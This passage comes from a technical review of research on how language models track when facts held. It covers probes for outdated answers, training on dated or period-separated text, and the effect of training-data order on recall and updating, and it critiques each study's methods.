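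In the earlier version of the paper, Qwen2.5 7B gave only 261 correct answers across all years, while roughly 870 of the queries from after its cutoff had unchanged answers. So *q* is at most about 0.3, and even a perfect error detector couldn't score much above 0.65. Real error detectors are far from perfect and would probably score near chance on this test, regardless of where the drift direction pointed.

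### How a model could register a change it never read about

When someone new takes over a post after the official cutoff, the probe must be detecting either reasons to expect a change or traces of text written after that date.

The simplest grounds are past rates of change. Elbadry and colleagues built a baseline that makes no use of the model's hidden states or answers. If *ρ* is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, the score for a query about year *t* is

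*s* = 1 − exp(−*ρ*(*t* − cutoff))

A club that has changed coach six times in twelve years has *ρ* = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.78 three years after the cutoff. A country that has changed its head of government twice in twelve years gets 0.39. The researchers compared this baseline with the probe on the same queries, excluding the 8% of queries about facts with no earlier change, which the formula can't rank.

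| Relation | AUROC from past rates | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All queries together | 0.709 | 0.905 |

Past rates of turnover alone do better than any of the methods based on error or uncertainty. The probe does better still, so the hidden states must contain more than these crude rates. But the extra information may not be about actual changes, because the baseline leaves out other things that help predict a change. It gives the same score to a coach appointed last week and one in a sixth season, if their clubs have the same history. It also ignores elections and term limits, which can make a change almost certain.

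In the Pennsylvania example, Governor Tom Wolf was in his second consecutive term, the most the state allows, and voters were due to choose his successor in November 2022. A model whose training data ended in September 2022 could have inferred that Wolf would be out of office by 2024 without any information about the election result.

The probe also learned from labelled examples of drift, which the baseline's formula did not use. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels and given the year in the query, the past rate of change, the current holder's time in office and any scheduled elections. If the probe still clearly outperformed it, ordinary forecasting would be a less convincing explanation for the probe's results.

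The probe's average AUROC was 0.78 on the facts with no earlier change. Past rates of change can't explain that result, although time in office or the type of organisation might.

Later text is harder to rule out, because developers' stated cutoffs are approximate. Elbadry and colleagues tested how much this imprecision matters by discarding every training fact whose label would change if the cutoff moved by up to a year. On a larger set of 18 relations, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. The probe is therefore robust to uncertainty about the cutoff, but a model may still have read about some of the changes, because the test facts stayed the same. Testing only on changes that happened well over a year after the stated cutoff would be more informative.

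The researchers also counted how often office-holders' names appear near dates or words like "former" in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The AUROC was 0.78 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.95 for the quarter with the most. Both explanations fit this pattern, because well-documented offices give a model more to base a forecast on and are also more likely to appear in stray later documents.

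Another possible source is a trace of when in training the model learned something. Krasheninnikov (2026), in *Fresh in memory*, could read such a trace from the hidden states of a model fine-tuned on six datasets one after another. But pre-training usually shuffles documents, so the trace wouldn't normally track calendar dates.

On this evidence, the probe most likely detects likely expiry, perhaps with some leaked knowledge of actual changes.

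### The same question for models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation of this kind mainly with an experiment on pairs of models. They gave both models in a pair identical questions about facts that changed between their cutoffs, and scored each model's hidden states with that model's own probe. For example, if a club changed coach in 2023, the fact has drifted for Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022, but not for Qwen2.5, whose cutoff is June 2024. Across twelve pairs, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score was between 0.975 and 0.998. Since the questions were identical, they conclude that each probe must be reading its model's knowledge.

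But Llama 2's probe was trained on labels that count a 2023 change as drift, while Qwen's was trained on labels that don't. Two probes trained on the same model's hidden states, one with each set of labels, would probably also disagree about these questions, even though the model's knowledge would be the same. Running this control would show how much of the gap comes from the labels alone.

The scored facts may also have been in the probes' training data. The comparison between Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 uses 985 queries, but a 20% test split of the 3,511 queries would contain only about 700, and only some of those would concern facts that changed between the two cutoffs. The researchers may have held out each fact in turn, as they did for some other tests. In the appendix, they confirm that the scored facts were held out for several of those tests, but they don't mention doing so for this one.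 If the probes were trained on these facts with opposite labels, opposite scores would be unsurprising.

Mistral 7B's cutoff is only three months before Llama 3.1 8B's, yet the probability for this pair was 0.992. Training data tends to cover the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people keep writing about events long afterwards. If the probes were reading what each model had learned about new facts, we would expect a much less clean separation between the two. The experiment therefore adds little to the evidence that models register actual changes.

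### Outdated and invented answers

When a model answers confidently about a drifted fact, it can name a real former office-holder (stale recall) or someone who never held the post (confabulation). In the earlier version of the paper, a separate probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This is useful for diagnosing errors, but it may have little to do with time. Tuchel's name is strongly associated with Paris Saint-Germain in the training text, while an invented coach's name has little or no association with the club. A probe that measured the strength of that association would separate the two kinds of answer without any information about when a coach left.

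The models' uncertainty also differs between these cases. Average entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens, was 1.1 for correct answers, 2.0 for stale recall and 2.9 for confabulations. But the ranges overlap so much that a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale answers, and 31% of stale answers were more confident than the median correct answer. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't help much either, because a model that has learned the wrong coach tends to give the same name each time.

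Elbadry and colleagues also divided the logit of each answer into contributions from the MLP layers. The average curves for stale and confabulated answers were very similar, with correlations from 0.82 to nearly 1. They take this to mean that the models retrieve both kinds of answer in the same way. The result is more direct evidence that the same layers promote both. Those layers could be using different information, and the success of the separate probe suggests that the hidden states do differ.

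### Whether the models use the signal

In their steering experiments, Elbadry and colleagues used a second direction, here called *u*, which they computed only from answers about heads of government. Adding *u* lowered the logits of outdated answers, but removing it changed few answers.

Part of the reason is that the two interventions differ greatly in size. With *u* scaled to length 1, they are

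removal: *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*

addition: *h* + *αu*

Removal takes away only the part of the hidden state that lies along *u*, which may be small. For addition, the researchers set *α* to the average length of a hidden state, so the change is about as large as the state itself. Redundancy in the model may be another reason.

The direction isn't specific to outdated answers either. When the model's answer was correct, adding the direction still lowered that answer's logit, and in three of five models it also raised the logits of past office-holders. Elbadry and colleagues therefore describe it as reflecting competition between candidate answers. Removing it affected confabulations most, changing up to 16% of them, as we might expect if those answers scored only slightly higher than the alternatives.

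None of this shows whether the models use the signal the probe detects, because *u* and the probe's direction share under 2% of their variance (a cosine of at most 0.14).

An unchanged name may also be the wrong thing to look for. A model that represents that a governor may have left office usually can't name the successor, so this representation would be more likely to lead to a warning, a refusal or a search. A better experiment would remove the probe's own direction and any others from which a new probe could recover drift, then check whether the model gives fewer warnings about old information.

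### Deciding what to look up

The signal could be useful even if models don't use it, because an outside system could use it to decide when to search. Elbadry and colleagues simulated this on held-out facts. They ranked the queries with each method, used the correct answer from a database for the top 20%, and kept the model's own answer for the rest.

| Method of choosing queries | Outdated facts found |
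|---|---|
| Drift probe | 63% |
| Past rates of change | 49% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Semantic entropy (uncertainty across repeated answers) | 24% |
| Random choice | 20% |

The drift probe's lead over the correctness probe is informative because both were trained on hidden states with labels. The drift probe's lead over past rates is smaller, at 14 percentage points. Past rates can also be used without access to a model's hidden states, which most users of commercial models don't have.

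First-token entropy found 45% of outdated facts in a fifth of the queries, which is hard to reconcile with its near-chance AUROC for detecting drift. In another simulation, which included only answers naming a real office-holder, the drift probe found 66% of outdated answers on average, while none of nine other methods found more than 34%. Uncertainty may therefore be more useful for catching invented names than for catching real but outdated ones.

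The simulation assumes that every search returns the right answer, so it measures only how well each method chooses queries. Choosing queries at random gave 71.7% accuracy at a 20% search budget, which implies that the models answered about 65% of queries correctly without search. That is roughly twice what the counts in the earlier version of the paper would allow, so the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the accuracy figures.

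For the 8% of queries about facts with no earlier change, choosing by past rates of change was no better than chance. The probe found 48% of the outdated facts in this group and first-token entropy found 44%, so the probe's lead over entropy nearly disappeared.

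## Training on dated text and on separate periods

Models trained on ordinary text learn only roughly when many facts held, so several groups have tried supplying the missing dates. One approach labels each document with its date and trains a single model on everything. The other separates the text by period, so that no model trains on text from after its cutoff date. Either approach could stop a model from placing Ronaldo at Juventus in 2012, but only labelling requires the model itself to connect facts with dates.

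### A year in front of every sentence

The labelling approach to dated facts goes back to Dhingra and colleagues in 2021. Their model, T5, learns by filling gaps in sentences. If *x* is a sentence with a gap and *y* is the missing text, ordinary training adjusts the parameters *θ* to raise P(*y* | *x*; *θ*). They added the article's year, *t*, so that training raises

P(*y* | *x*, *t*; *θ*)

In practice, they simply put a short string such as "year: 2014" in front of each sentence.

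The single-year models trained for comparison instead compute P(*y* | *x*; *θ*(*t*)). The year determines which of nine networks receives the question, so no network has to process the year itself. The dated model has one set of parameters for all nine years, so it can answer the same question differently for different years only by using the prefix.

On TempLAMA questions from the training period, the prefix raised the score by only 1.5 points. The table gives the other comparisons. For 2019 and 2020, the single-year column uses the 2018 model.

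| Test | Undated | Single-year | Dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in news, 2010 to 2018 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Gaps in news, 2019 to 2020 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| TempLAMA, 2019 to 2020 | 19.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Perplexity on news, 2010 to 2018 (lower is better) | 11.7 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Perplexity on news, 2019 to 2020 (lower is better) | 14.4 | 23.3 | 13.6 |

The single-year models did best at filling in blanks in news text from their own years, but together they have nine times as many parameters as the dated model. The dated model led on 2019 and 2020 because it was better at carrying forward answers that had stayed the same. None of the models predicted any changes.

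On a question about the head of the British government in 2011, the undated model answered Theresa May, who took office in 2016, while the dated model correctly answered David Cameron. The comparison is a little unfair, because the undated model never received the year in this test. The prefix helped larger models more. It made no real difference at 110 million parameters, but added 1.6 points at 737 million and 2.1 at 11 billion.

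### Confidence about years beyond the data

A model that links facts to dates should assign less confidence to its answers as the year in the question moves past its training data, especially for facts that change often. Dhingra and colleagues tested this with 86 manually written questions whose answers were all cities or countries. Some answers change every year (where the NBA All-Star Game will be), some every few years (where an athlete plays) and some almost never (where the Space Needle is). The researchers moved the year in each question forward to 2029 and measured the entropy of the model's predictions.

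A T5 model without the extra training on news had low, flat entropy for all three groups, meaning it stayed confident however far in the future the question was set. Both news-trained models became less certain as questions were set further ahead, and were least certain about the answers that change most often. The dated model's entropy stayed roughly level for the two stable groups until 2022, then rose even for landmarks.

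This is evidence that the model uses the labels for more than looking up answers in a memorized list. It had no training examples labelled 2019 or later, and a list covering 2010 to 2018 would not explain why its uncertainty grew faster about the All-Star Game than about the Space Needle. But an unfamiliar prefix such as "year: 2027" might raise entropy on any question, which could explain the results after 2022. The undated model also ranked the groups correctly when the question began with "In 2025", so a model can evidently learn much of this from ordinary news text without labels.

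### The cost of adding a year

Date labels made the biggest difference when the researchers added news from 2019 to models trained on 2010 to 2018. They drew a share *α* of the new training examples from 2019 and the rest from the earlier years. The undated model improved on 2019 but got worse on the earlier years at every value of *α*. The dated model lost very little on those years as long as *α* was no more than 0.6. With *α* at 0.5, the dated model needed 10,000 further steps to match one trained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

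This is probably because the label lets the model learn new facts without weakening old ones. If Juventus appears after "year: 2019", the model can learn it and still link Real Madrid to earlier labels. A model trained without dates can only make one club more likely by making the other less likely.

### Dates and other labels since 2021

*A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes TLM-1, the most direct recent successor to the T5 models that Dhingra and colleagues trained. It has about 400 million parameters, fewer than the largest of those models. Duderstadt and Helm started from an existing undated model and trained it further on 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. Each text begins with one of 30 new tokens, one per year. They hid that token 90% of the time during training, so the model learned to predict the year from the text as well as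 the text from the year.

All 30 tokens started with the same vector, and nothing in the training objective marks 1995 as closer to 1996 than to 2015. After training, though, the vectors lay along a curve in almost perfect chronological order (Kendall's τ = 0.98). The analysis of word embeddings showed that word statistics alone can produce such an order, so the order doesn't mean that the model uses the year to select facts.

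In one example, it clearly didn't. Given any of the 30 years and the sentence "President [blank] made a speech today", TLM-1 always ranked Obama first. Duderstadt and Helm got better answers by turning the question around with Bayes' rule. If *F* is the name, *C* the rest of the sentence and *T* the year, then

P(*F* | *C*, *T*) = P(*F* | *C*) × P(*T* | *F*, *C*) / P(*T* | *C*)

They took the model's four most likely names, gave each the same starting probability in place of P(*F* | *C*), and used the model to predict which years fit the sentence completed with each name. This recovered each president's term, so TLM-1 could predict the right years from a name even though it could not predict the right name from a year.

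Duderstadt and Helm suggest that the undated starting model or uneven training data favoured Obama too strongly. Hiding the year tokens may also matter, because the model could see the year in only about a tenth of its training examples and so had little practice using it. Duderstadt and Helm expect that hiding the year less often would improve direct answers but make the model worse at dating texts.

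Researchers have attached other kinds of label to documents in larger training runs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary training on standard benchmarks with a third less data, and models with up to 8 billion parameters also improved. Scrambled domain names worked too, so the label seems to help mainly by showing which documents belong together, which a date could also do.

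A year may be too coarse a label to speed up training in general. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that adding full web addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without them, while rough quality scores and topic labels didn't help. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, got the same saving with finer quality scores. Even 576 combinations of topic and format were too coarse to help, and a year label would have a few dozen values at most. However, these experiments didn't include dates, and their benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning. A year label could improve answers about who held an office in 2011 without changing the benchmark scores.

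Training with labels can also hurt performance on the many questions that have none. Models that always had a web domain during training scored 29% on one set of science questions without it, down from 43%, which is why the last tenth of training omits it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports, from experiments on artificial languages, that labels can make a model worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short context. A model that always received the date might similarly become worse at working out the period of an undated question.

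### Experts for two-year periods

Faro and colleagues keep periods apart in TiMoE. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a separate model, or expert, with 480 million parameters on each. When a question arrives with a date, the system switches off every expert whose period ends after that date and combines the rest. For the next token *y* after the text *x*,

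log P(*y* | *x*) = log Σ *w*(*k*) exp(log P*ₖ*(*y* | *x*))

where *k* runs over the remaining experts and the weights *w*(*k*) add up to 1. The experts supply log-probabilities, but the formula amounts to a weighted average of their ordinary probabilities.

Masking prevents answers from the future but not outdated ones. Suppose a question from 2020 asks for Ronaldo's club, and the four eligible experts give these probabilities:

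| Expert | Real Madrid | Juventus |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2015–16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2017–18 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2019–20 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, Real Madrid ranks above Juventus, 0.45 to 0.18. This is the same averaging problem, now across several models. If the newest expert has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, Juventus ranks first, 0.43 to 0.24. Faro and colleagues tried equal weights, weights from a small trained network called a router, and CoAdapt, which trains the router and the experts together.

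It is also unclear how strict the mask is. According to the abstract, it excludes every expert whose period ends after the question's date, but according to the introduction, it also keeps experts whose training data "aligns with" that date. If the model can use the 2021–22 expert for a question from 2021, it can draw on text from a year later.

TSQA, built to test the system, contains 10,063 multiple-choice questions covering the same years. Each question has four options, one of which is right for the year in question. The others are labelled past (correct earlier), future (correct later) or irrelevant (never correct). The two versions with a router scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters.

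| Type of wrong answer | Reported effect of TiMoE |
|---|---|
| Past | Fewer than the ordinary models |
| Future | Up to 15% fewer |
| Irrelevant | Fewer than the ordinary models |

It isn't clear how much of the improvement concerns the future, because the paper plots the full breakdown without giving the percentages, and its conclusion applies the 15% to temporally inconsistent answers in general. The comparison also favours TiMoE in two ways. Its six experts have 2.9 billion parameters in total, so the system isn't much smaller than the models it was compared with. The ordinary models also had to interpret a date written in the prompt, while in TiMoE the date controlled a switch outside the network.

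Dividing the data lowered performance on general benchmarks. Across eight of them, CoAdapt with all six experts switched on averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all the text, a relative loss of about 5.6%. Each expert learned from 9 to 25 billion tokens, and combining them didn't fully make up for the text each had missed.

### Models that stop at a date

Other developers train a complete model for each cutoff. Economists who want to test forecasts have driven much of this work. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several earlier model families. The table adds some recent ones.

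| Models | Parameters | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT | Same as the smallest GPT-2 | Yearly, 2011 to 2022 |
| ChronoGPT | About 1.5 billion | Yearly, 1999 to 2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Yearly, 2013 to 2024 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several, 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | Before 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | End of 1930 |

Post-training can undo this separation, because people or models with modern knowledge write most instruction-response examples. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a modern model to turn documents from each period into questions and answers. The model could use only words from the source document and a fixed list of words like "and" and "they", and a program rejected any example that broke this rule. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4.1 to reject any example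 that seemed to need knowledge from after 1999, and used the remaining examples for every version of ChronoGPT-Instruct.

They then gave each version a list of three US presidents with the years they took office, followed by a fourth year and a blank. Across 26 versions and six elections, the models correctly named the president in 67 of 83 cases inside their training period and in none of the 73 cases after it. On a similar test about major events, such as the SARS outbreak, the models got 76 of 80 right inside the period and none of 76 after it.

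The zeros are good evidence that little later text leaked into the training data, but they don't show that the models represent time. The version whose data stops in 2012 answered "Bill Gates" when asked about the president who took office in 2021. Its data contained no information about that election, but the answer also gave no sign that the question was about a time after the data ended.

Mistakes about years inside the training period are more informative. The versions whose training data stops in 2010 to 2014 all correctly named Barack Obama for 2009. All ten versions that stop in 2015 or later answered "George W.", even though their training data covered the relevant years and the prompt listed George W. Bush as taking office in 2001. The cutoff kept later facts out of the training data but did not help these versions distinguish 2001 from 2009.

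Training on separate periods and training on dated text differ mainly in whether the network needs to represent the date. A model that has never trained on later text avoids anachronism because it has no later facts to mention, so it doesn't need to represent the date its developers chose. If all its text came from a single year, knowing the year would not help it predict that text, by the mutual-information argument. A model trained on dated text sees both Real Madrid and Juventus given as the same player's club and must use the date labels to separate them. This is harder but could teach it how facts relate to dates. A model with a cutoff still has to separate facts from different years before the cutoff, where its text is usually undated.

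A model used for forecasting may only need to lack knowledge of later events. Yan et al. used DatedGPT to classify 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. The 2024 version's classifications predicted the next day's returns better than those of versions whose training text stopped before the headline's year (33 basis points per standard deviation of the signal, compared with 28). Later knowledge can apparently influence a judgement even when the question isn't about later events. He et al. found less of this effect, since their newest version wasn't consistently the best. Training on separate periods also produces weaker models. Evaluators preferred ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers to those of a Qwen model of similar size only 13 to 17% of the time, though Qwen had trained on about 31 times as much text.

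### Models of the past on Chronologic

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers also trained a second model with the same design on modern web text. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud describes Talkie as basically unaware of its cutoff and so far unable to work out the date.

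*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can represent particular times and places between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions draw on 187 texts, including diaries, textbooks and trial records. Each question describes a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and asks for an answer that fits it.

The first way measures how much probability a model gives to the authentic answer compared with wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base version scored highest in every category. It chose the authentic text in 40% of the gap-filling questions, compared with 18% for its modern twin and 11% for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B. Style explains part of this, because a model trained on modern prose tends to give modern prose a higher probability. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on period text raised its gap-filling score from 9% to 36%, close to Talkie's.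 So a model trained on later text can still do well on this test if it also trains on enough text from the period.

In the second method, models write their own answers and other models judge them. The last column gives the average difference between the date a classifier assigned to the writing and the date requested. A positive number means the writing seemed too modern.

| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge and inference | Error in years |
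|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6 | 33 | 23 | +12.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 44 | 69 | +27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 39 | 54 | 63 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 68 | 93 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong contexts | 84 | 54 | 86 | −3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93 | 71 | 96 | +4.0 |

The commercial models do much better here. Much of their lead must come from scale, reasoning and better instruction tuning, since Talkie had trouble even following the format of some questions. The table therefore can't show whether modern text helps or harms a model of the past.

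The dates are more relevant to whether a model can separate periods. Talkie had no modern prose to imitate, yet its writing seemed on average more than twelve years too late. Underwood and colleagues point out that training only on pre-1930 text doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the differences between periods within that text. They add that Talkie probably trained on more books from the later decades, which would make its style more like theirs. GPT-6 Astra came much closer to the requested dates despite training on text from many periods.

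GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when the researchers paired questions with descriptions taken from other questions, which shows that the model uses the description it receives. The descriptions also include nationality, genre and sometimes the author's background, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the date alone, as swapping only the year would.

### When the document's date is wrong

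Both approaches depend on dates that are often wrong. TiMoE and DatedGPT use the date when a program collected a web page, but a page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. This error is fairly harmless for a model with a cutoff, because a page collected in 2015 can't contain news from 2016. It matters more when the date is used as a label, because the model then learns facts from the 1990s under the label "2015". It also affects TiMoE, whose newest expert may have learned much from old pages. Faro and colleagues say this can leave current facts underrepresented in each slice.

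Dates that are too early cause the opposite problem, exposing a model to facts from after its cutoff. Scanned documents can carry the wrong date, as He and colleagues warn, and Levine and colleagues add that old books may contain modern introductions and footnotes. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, all of which came after its cutoff, although its developers had filtered the text for anachronisms. Modern software for transcribing scans can also insert modern facts into old pages. A few such documents can defeat the purpose of a strict cutoff, but they would do little harm to a model trained on dated text if plenty of that text is correctly labelled.

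Even an accurate publication date doesn't establish when the events in a document happened. In the news that Dhingra and colleagues used, 3.9% of sentences name a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% name the year of publication. So nearly half of the sentences with a year refer to a year other than the publication year. The share referring to other years is probably lower among sentences that name no year, since reporters seldom state the current year.

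A model trained on dated text has to keep the date a text was written separate from the date of the events it describes. To test this, researchers could label a prompt "year: 2024" and ask who Ronaldo played for in 2010. A model that separates the two dates would answer Real Madrid, while one that had only learned to match answers to labels would answer Al Nassr, his club in 2024.

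## The order of training data and later updates

A date label shows which period a text belongs to, but a model might also infer the period from the order of its training text. If it were trained on text about Ronaldo's years at Real Madrid before text about his move to Juventus, we might expect it to learn which club came first. Zhao and Zhu tested this with records of invented people, which they could reorder without changing anything else.

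### Ordered and shuffled biographies

The training data describes 25,000 invented people for the smallest models and more for the larger ones. Each person appears in 1,000 short records spread over 2000 to 2024, or about 40 a year. Every record gives the person's birthday and birthplace, which never change; university and field of study, which typically change three times; and employer and employer's city, which change about ten times.

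Zhao and Zhu built six training sets from these records. Three have each person's records in chronological order, and the other three have all the records in random order. For each order, one set has the year at the start of every record, one has it at the start of a random half, and one leaves it out. They then trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million parameters from scratch on each set, with five passes through the records in the main experiments.

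The model that read shuffled, dated records learned to answer questions about every year tested, and was already doing well during its first pass. The model that read ordered, dated records mainly did well on questions about the period it had just read about. It answered questions about 2005 well while reading records from around that year, but badly once it moved on to later years. This repeated in every pass. After five passes, it had read about 200 records of where each person worked in 2005, all labelled with the year, but still couldn't reliably answer questions about where they worked that year.

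This counterintuitive result follows from the earlier point that knowing the year helps little when records come in order. In the ordered text, about 99% of consecutive records about a person give the same values, compared with about 20% in the shuffled text.

Activation patching supports this explanation. Zhao and Zhu took 115 questions whose answer for a past year differed from the answer for 2024, and copied activations from the 2024 run into the past-year run. In the shuffled model, the year already affected the position that produces the answer at the first attention layer. In the ordered model, the effect built up slowly across the layers and was much weaker.

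Some of the ordered model's failure is probably forgetting, because training on later records changes the same weights that stored the earlier ones. If the weights no longer store an employer, the model can't recall it even by using the year.

The shuffled models have a different weakness. The 110-million-parameter model trained on half-dated records answered 98% of dated questions correctly, but only 25% of questions with no year, for which the right answer is the person's latest job. This is another example of the averaging problem.

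The model could also have reached 98% by learning each year separately, without storing start and end dates. A harder test would be to remove one person's records for 2012 and then ask who employed them that year. If the person had the same employer in 2011 and 2013, a model that stored the interval would still answer correctly.

### The cost of changing a fact

Ordered training does help models learn new facts faster. To change a fact, Zhao and Zhu train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on a sentence that gives the new value. They stop when the model gives the new value a higher probability than any old one. The table shows the median number of steps needed to change a known person's latest value, first for the ordered model and then for the shuffled one.

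| Records with a year | 110M | 350M | 682M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 / 88 | 50 / 116 | 49 / 118 |
| Half | 53 / 75 | 50.5 / 94 | 50 / 100 |
| All | 53 / 73 | 55 / 90 | 54 / 87.5 |

The ordered models need 27 to 58% fewer steps. They save a similar amount (29 to 54%) when learning a fact about someone new.

In the first row, the shuffled models that never saw a year were the slowest to update at every size, and adding years made shuffled models update faster. This suggests that keeping track of dates is not what makes shuffled models slow to update.

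Zhao and Zhu derive a formula, which they call a step law, to explain the difference:

steps ≈ *D* / (*η* *A* ‖*g*‖₁)

*D* is the gap the update must close, measured as log P(old value) − log P(new value) before it starts. The gradient *g* measures how strongly each adapter weight affects the new value's probability, and ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. On the first step, the Adam optimiser moves each weight by about the learning rate *η*, regardless of the size of its gradient, so the gap closes by about *η*‖*g*‖₁. The constant *A*, fitted once at 1.27, accounts for the average step closing more of the gap than the first.

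Across all the models, the predicted and observed numbers of steps correlate at 0.91. The ordered models have similar gaps to close, but at the start they close them about 2.5 times as fast, mostly because the gradients in their middle layers are larger.

The law is less exact for particular pairs. For the smallest models with full dates, the ordered model's gap is 1.03 times as large as the shuffled model's and its gradient is 2.02 times as large, so it should need about 51% as many steps. It needed 73%. The main reason is probably that shuffled models speed up more during an update. When Zhao and Zhu fitted *A* separately for each model, they got 1.42 to 1.67 for shuffled models and 1.19 to 1.41 for ordered ones.

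### Shuffling the past and ordering the present

To make a model that remembers every period and is also easy to update, Zhao and Zhu shuffled the records from before 2021, with their years, and presented each person's later records in order, with the year on only half of them. This was the only training set that produced a model that did well on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. The model needed 16 to 44% fewer steps per update than one trained on the same records fully shuffled, and the updates damaged 5 to 57% fewer facts about other people.

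The design also worked for invented software tools whose details change from version to version. The mixed model gave the latest value 98% of the time when the question didn't give a version number, compared with 26% for the fully shuffled model. Both models were almost perfect when the question named the version.

Zhao and Zhu then tried the idea on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model. They trained it further on 5,324 real facts that changed between 2001 and 2023, such as who coached Tottenham Hotspur. Questions that didn't mention a year covered 2016 to 2023 and were in chronological order, while questions that mentioned a year covered the whole period and were shuffled. They also mixed in ordinary web text to protect the model's general abilities.

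Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on questions about current facts that gave no year, and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years. The original model needed 1.3 times as many steps as the updated model to learn later changes, and a version trained on the same material in shuffled order needed 1.8 times as many.

However, the extra training contained the answers to these questions, so the scores mainly show that one model can hold both a fact's history and its latest value, not that it got better at dating facts in general. On similar facts left out of the extra training, the model got wrong about a quarter of the questions about past years that it had previously answered correctly, whether the recent material was in order or shuffled.

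The order of the material matters for undated questions. When Zhao and Zhu gave one of their small shuffled models the same kind of extra training, its accuracy on current facts rose from 25% to 93% with ordered records but fell to 22% with the same records shuffled. However, a model trained this way may simply give the answer it read last, without representing the present at all. If so, further training on old newspapers would presumably make its "current" answers outdated.

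### Ordered training on web text

Real text is much messier than these biographies, and its dates are often missing or misleading. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordered and shuffled training on such text, using models with 6 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The ordered model read web pages in the order in which a crawler collected them, from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens per year. The researchers saved a copy of the model after each year's data.

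They tested the models on KairosQA, the benchmark that supplied the facts for the Gemma experiment. It has 7,167 questions, mostly about sports teams, awards and official positions. Each question names a year, and the wrong options are mainly answers that were right in nearby years. Each prompt includes five solved examples from the same year.

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020, and fell almost to chance for 2024, even though its training data included pages from that year. Open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 showed a similar decline. Each version of the ordered model instead did best on the year just before its data ended. The table gives the final ordered version's accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

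| Year in the question | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 34.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 38.3 |

The model trained on ordered data lagged behind the one trained on shuffled data in general ability for the first half of training, but had caught up by the end.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the shuffled model's data ran only from 2020 to 2024. But the shuffled model probably didn't lack recent text. If its tokens were spread evenly over those five years, it read about 500 billion from 2024, more than the ordered model did. Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled training favors older facts because they recur in every later crawl.

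Like Zhao and Zhu's results, these show that ordered training favours recent facts at the expense of older ones, but the loss here is much smaller. The final model's accuracy for 2018 is only 4.5 points below its accuracy for its best year. This may be because later web pages keep repeating old facts, whereas an artificial person's 2005 employer disappears from the records once that person changes jobs.

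The two studies differ more on shuffled training. Zhao and Zhu's shuffled models handled every year well, while Fabre and colleagues' shuffled model did badly on recent ones. The artificial biographies cover every year equally, and the dated sets always give the year in the same place. Web text has neither property, so shuffling it hides the order of events, and the text doesn't reliably provide dates to replace that information.

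Fabre and colleagues describe the ordered model's knowledge as both more up to date and more temporally precise, but the evidence that it is more up to date is much stronger. A model that mostly ignored the year and favored the data it was trained on last would also do best on recent years. The final model beats chance on 2018, which suggests that it makes some use of the date, but it picks the wrong option about two-thirds of the time.

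They also tried to recover the older facts. Averaging the weights of the yearly versions gave lower accuracy than the final version in every year, whatever proportions they used. Mixing pages from 2020 into the last stage of training slightly improved some older answers but made the model worse on 2021 to 2025.

### Yearly checkpoints

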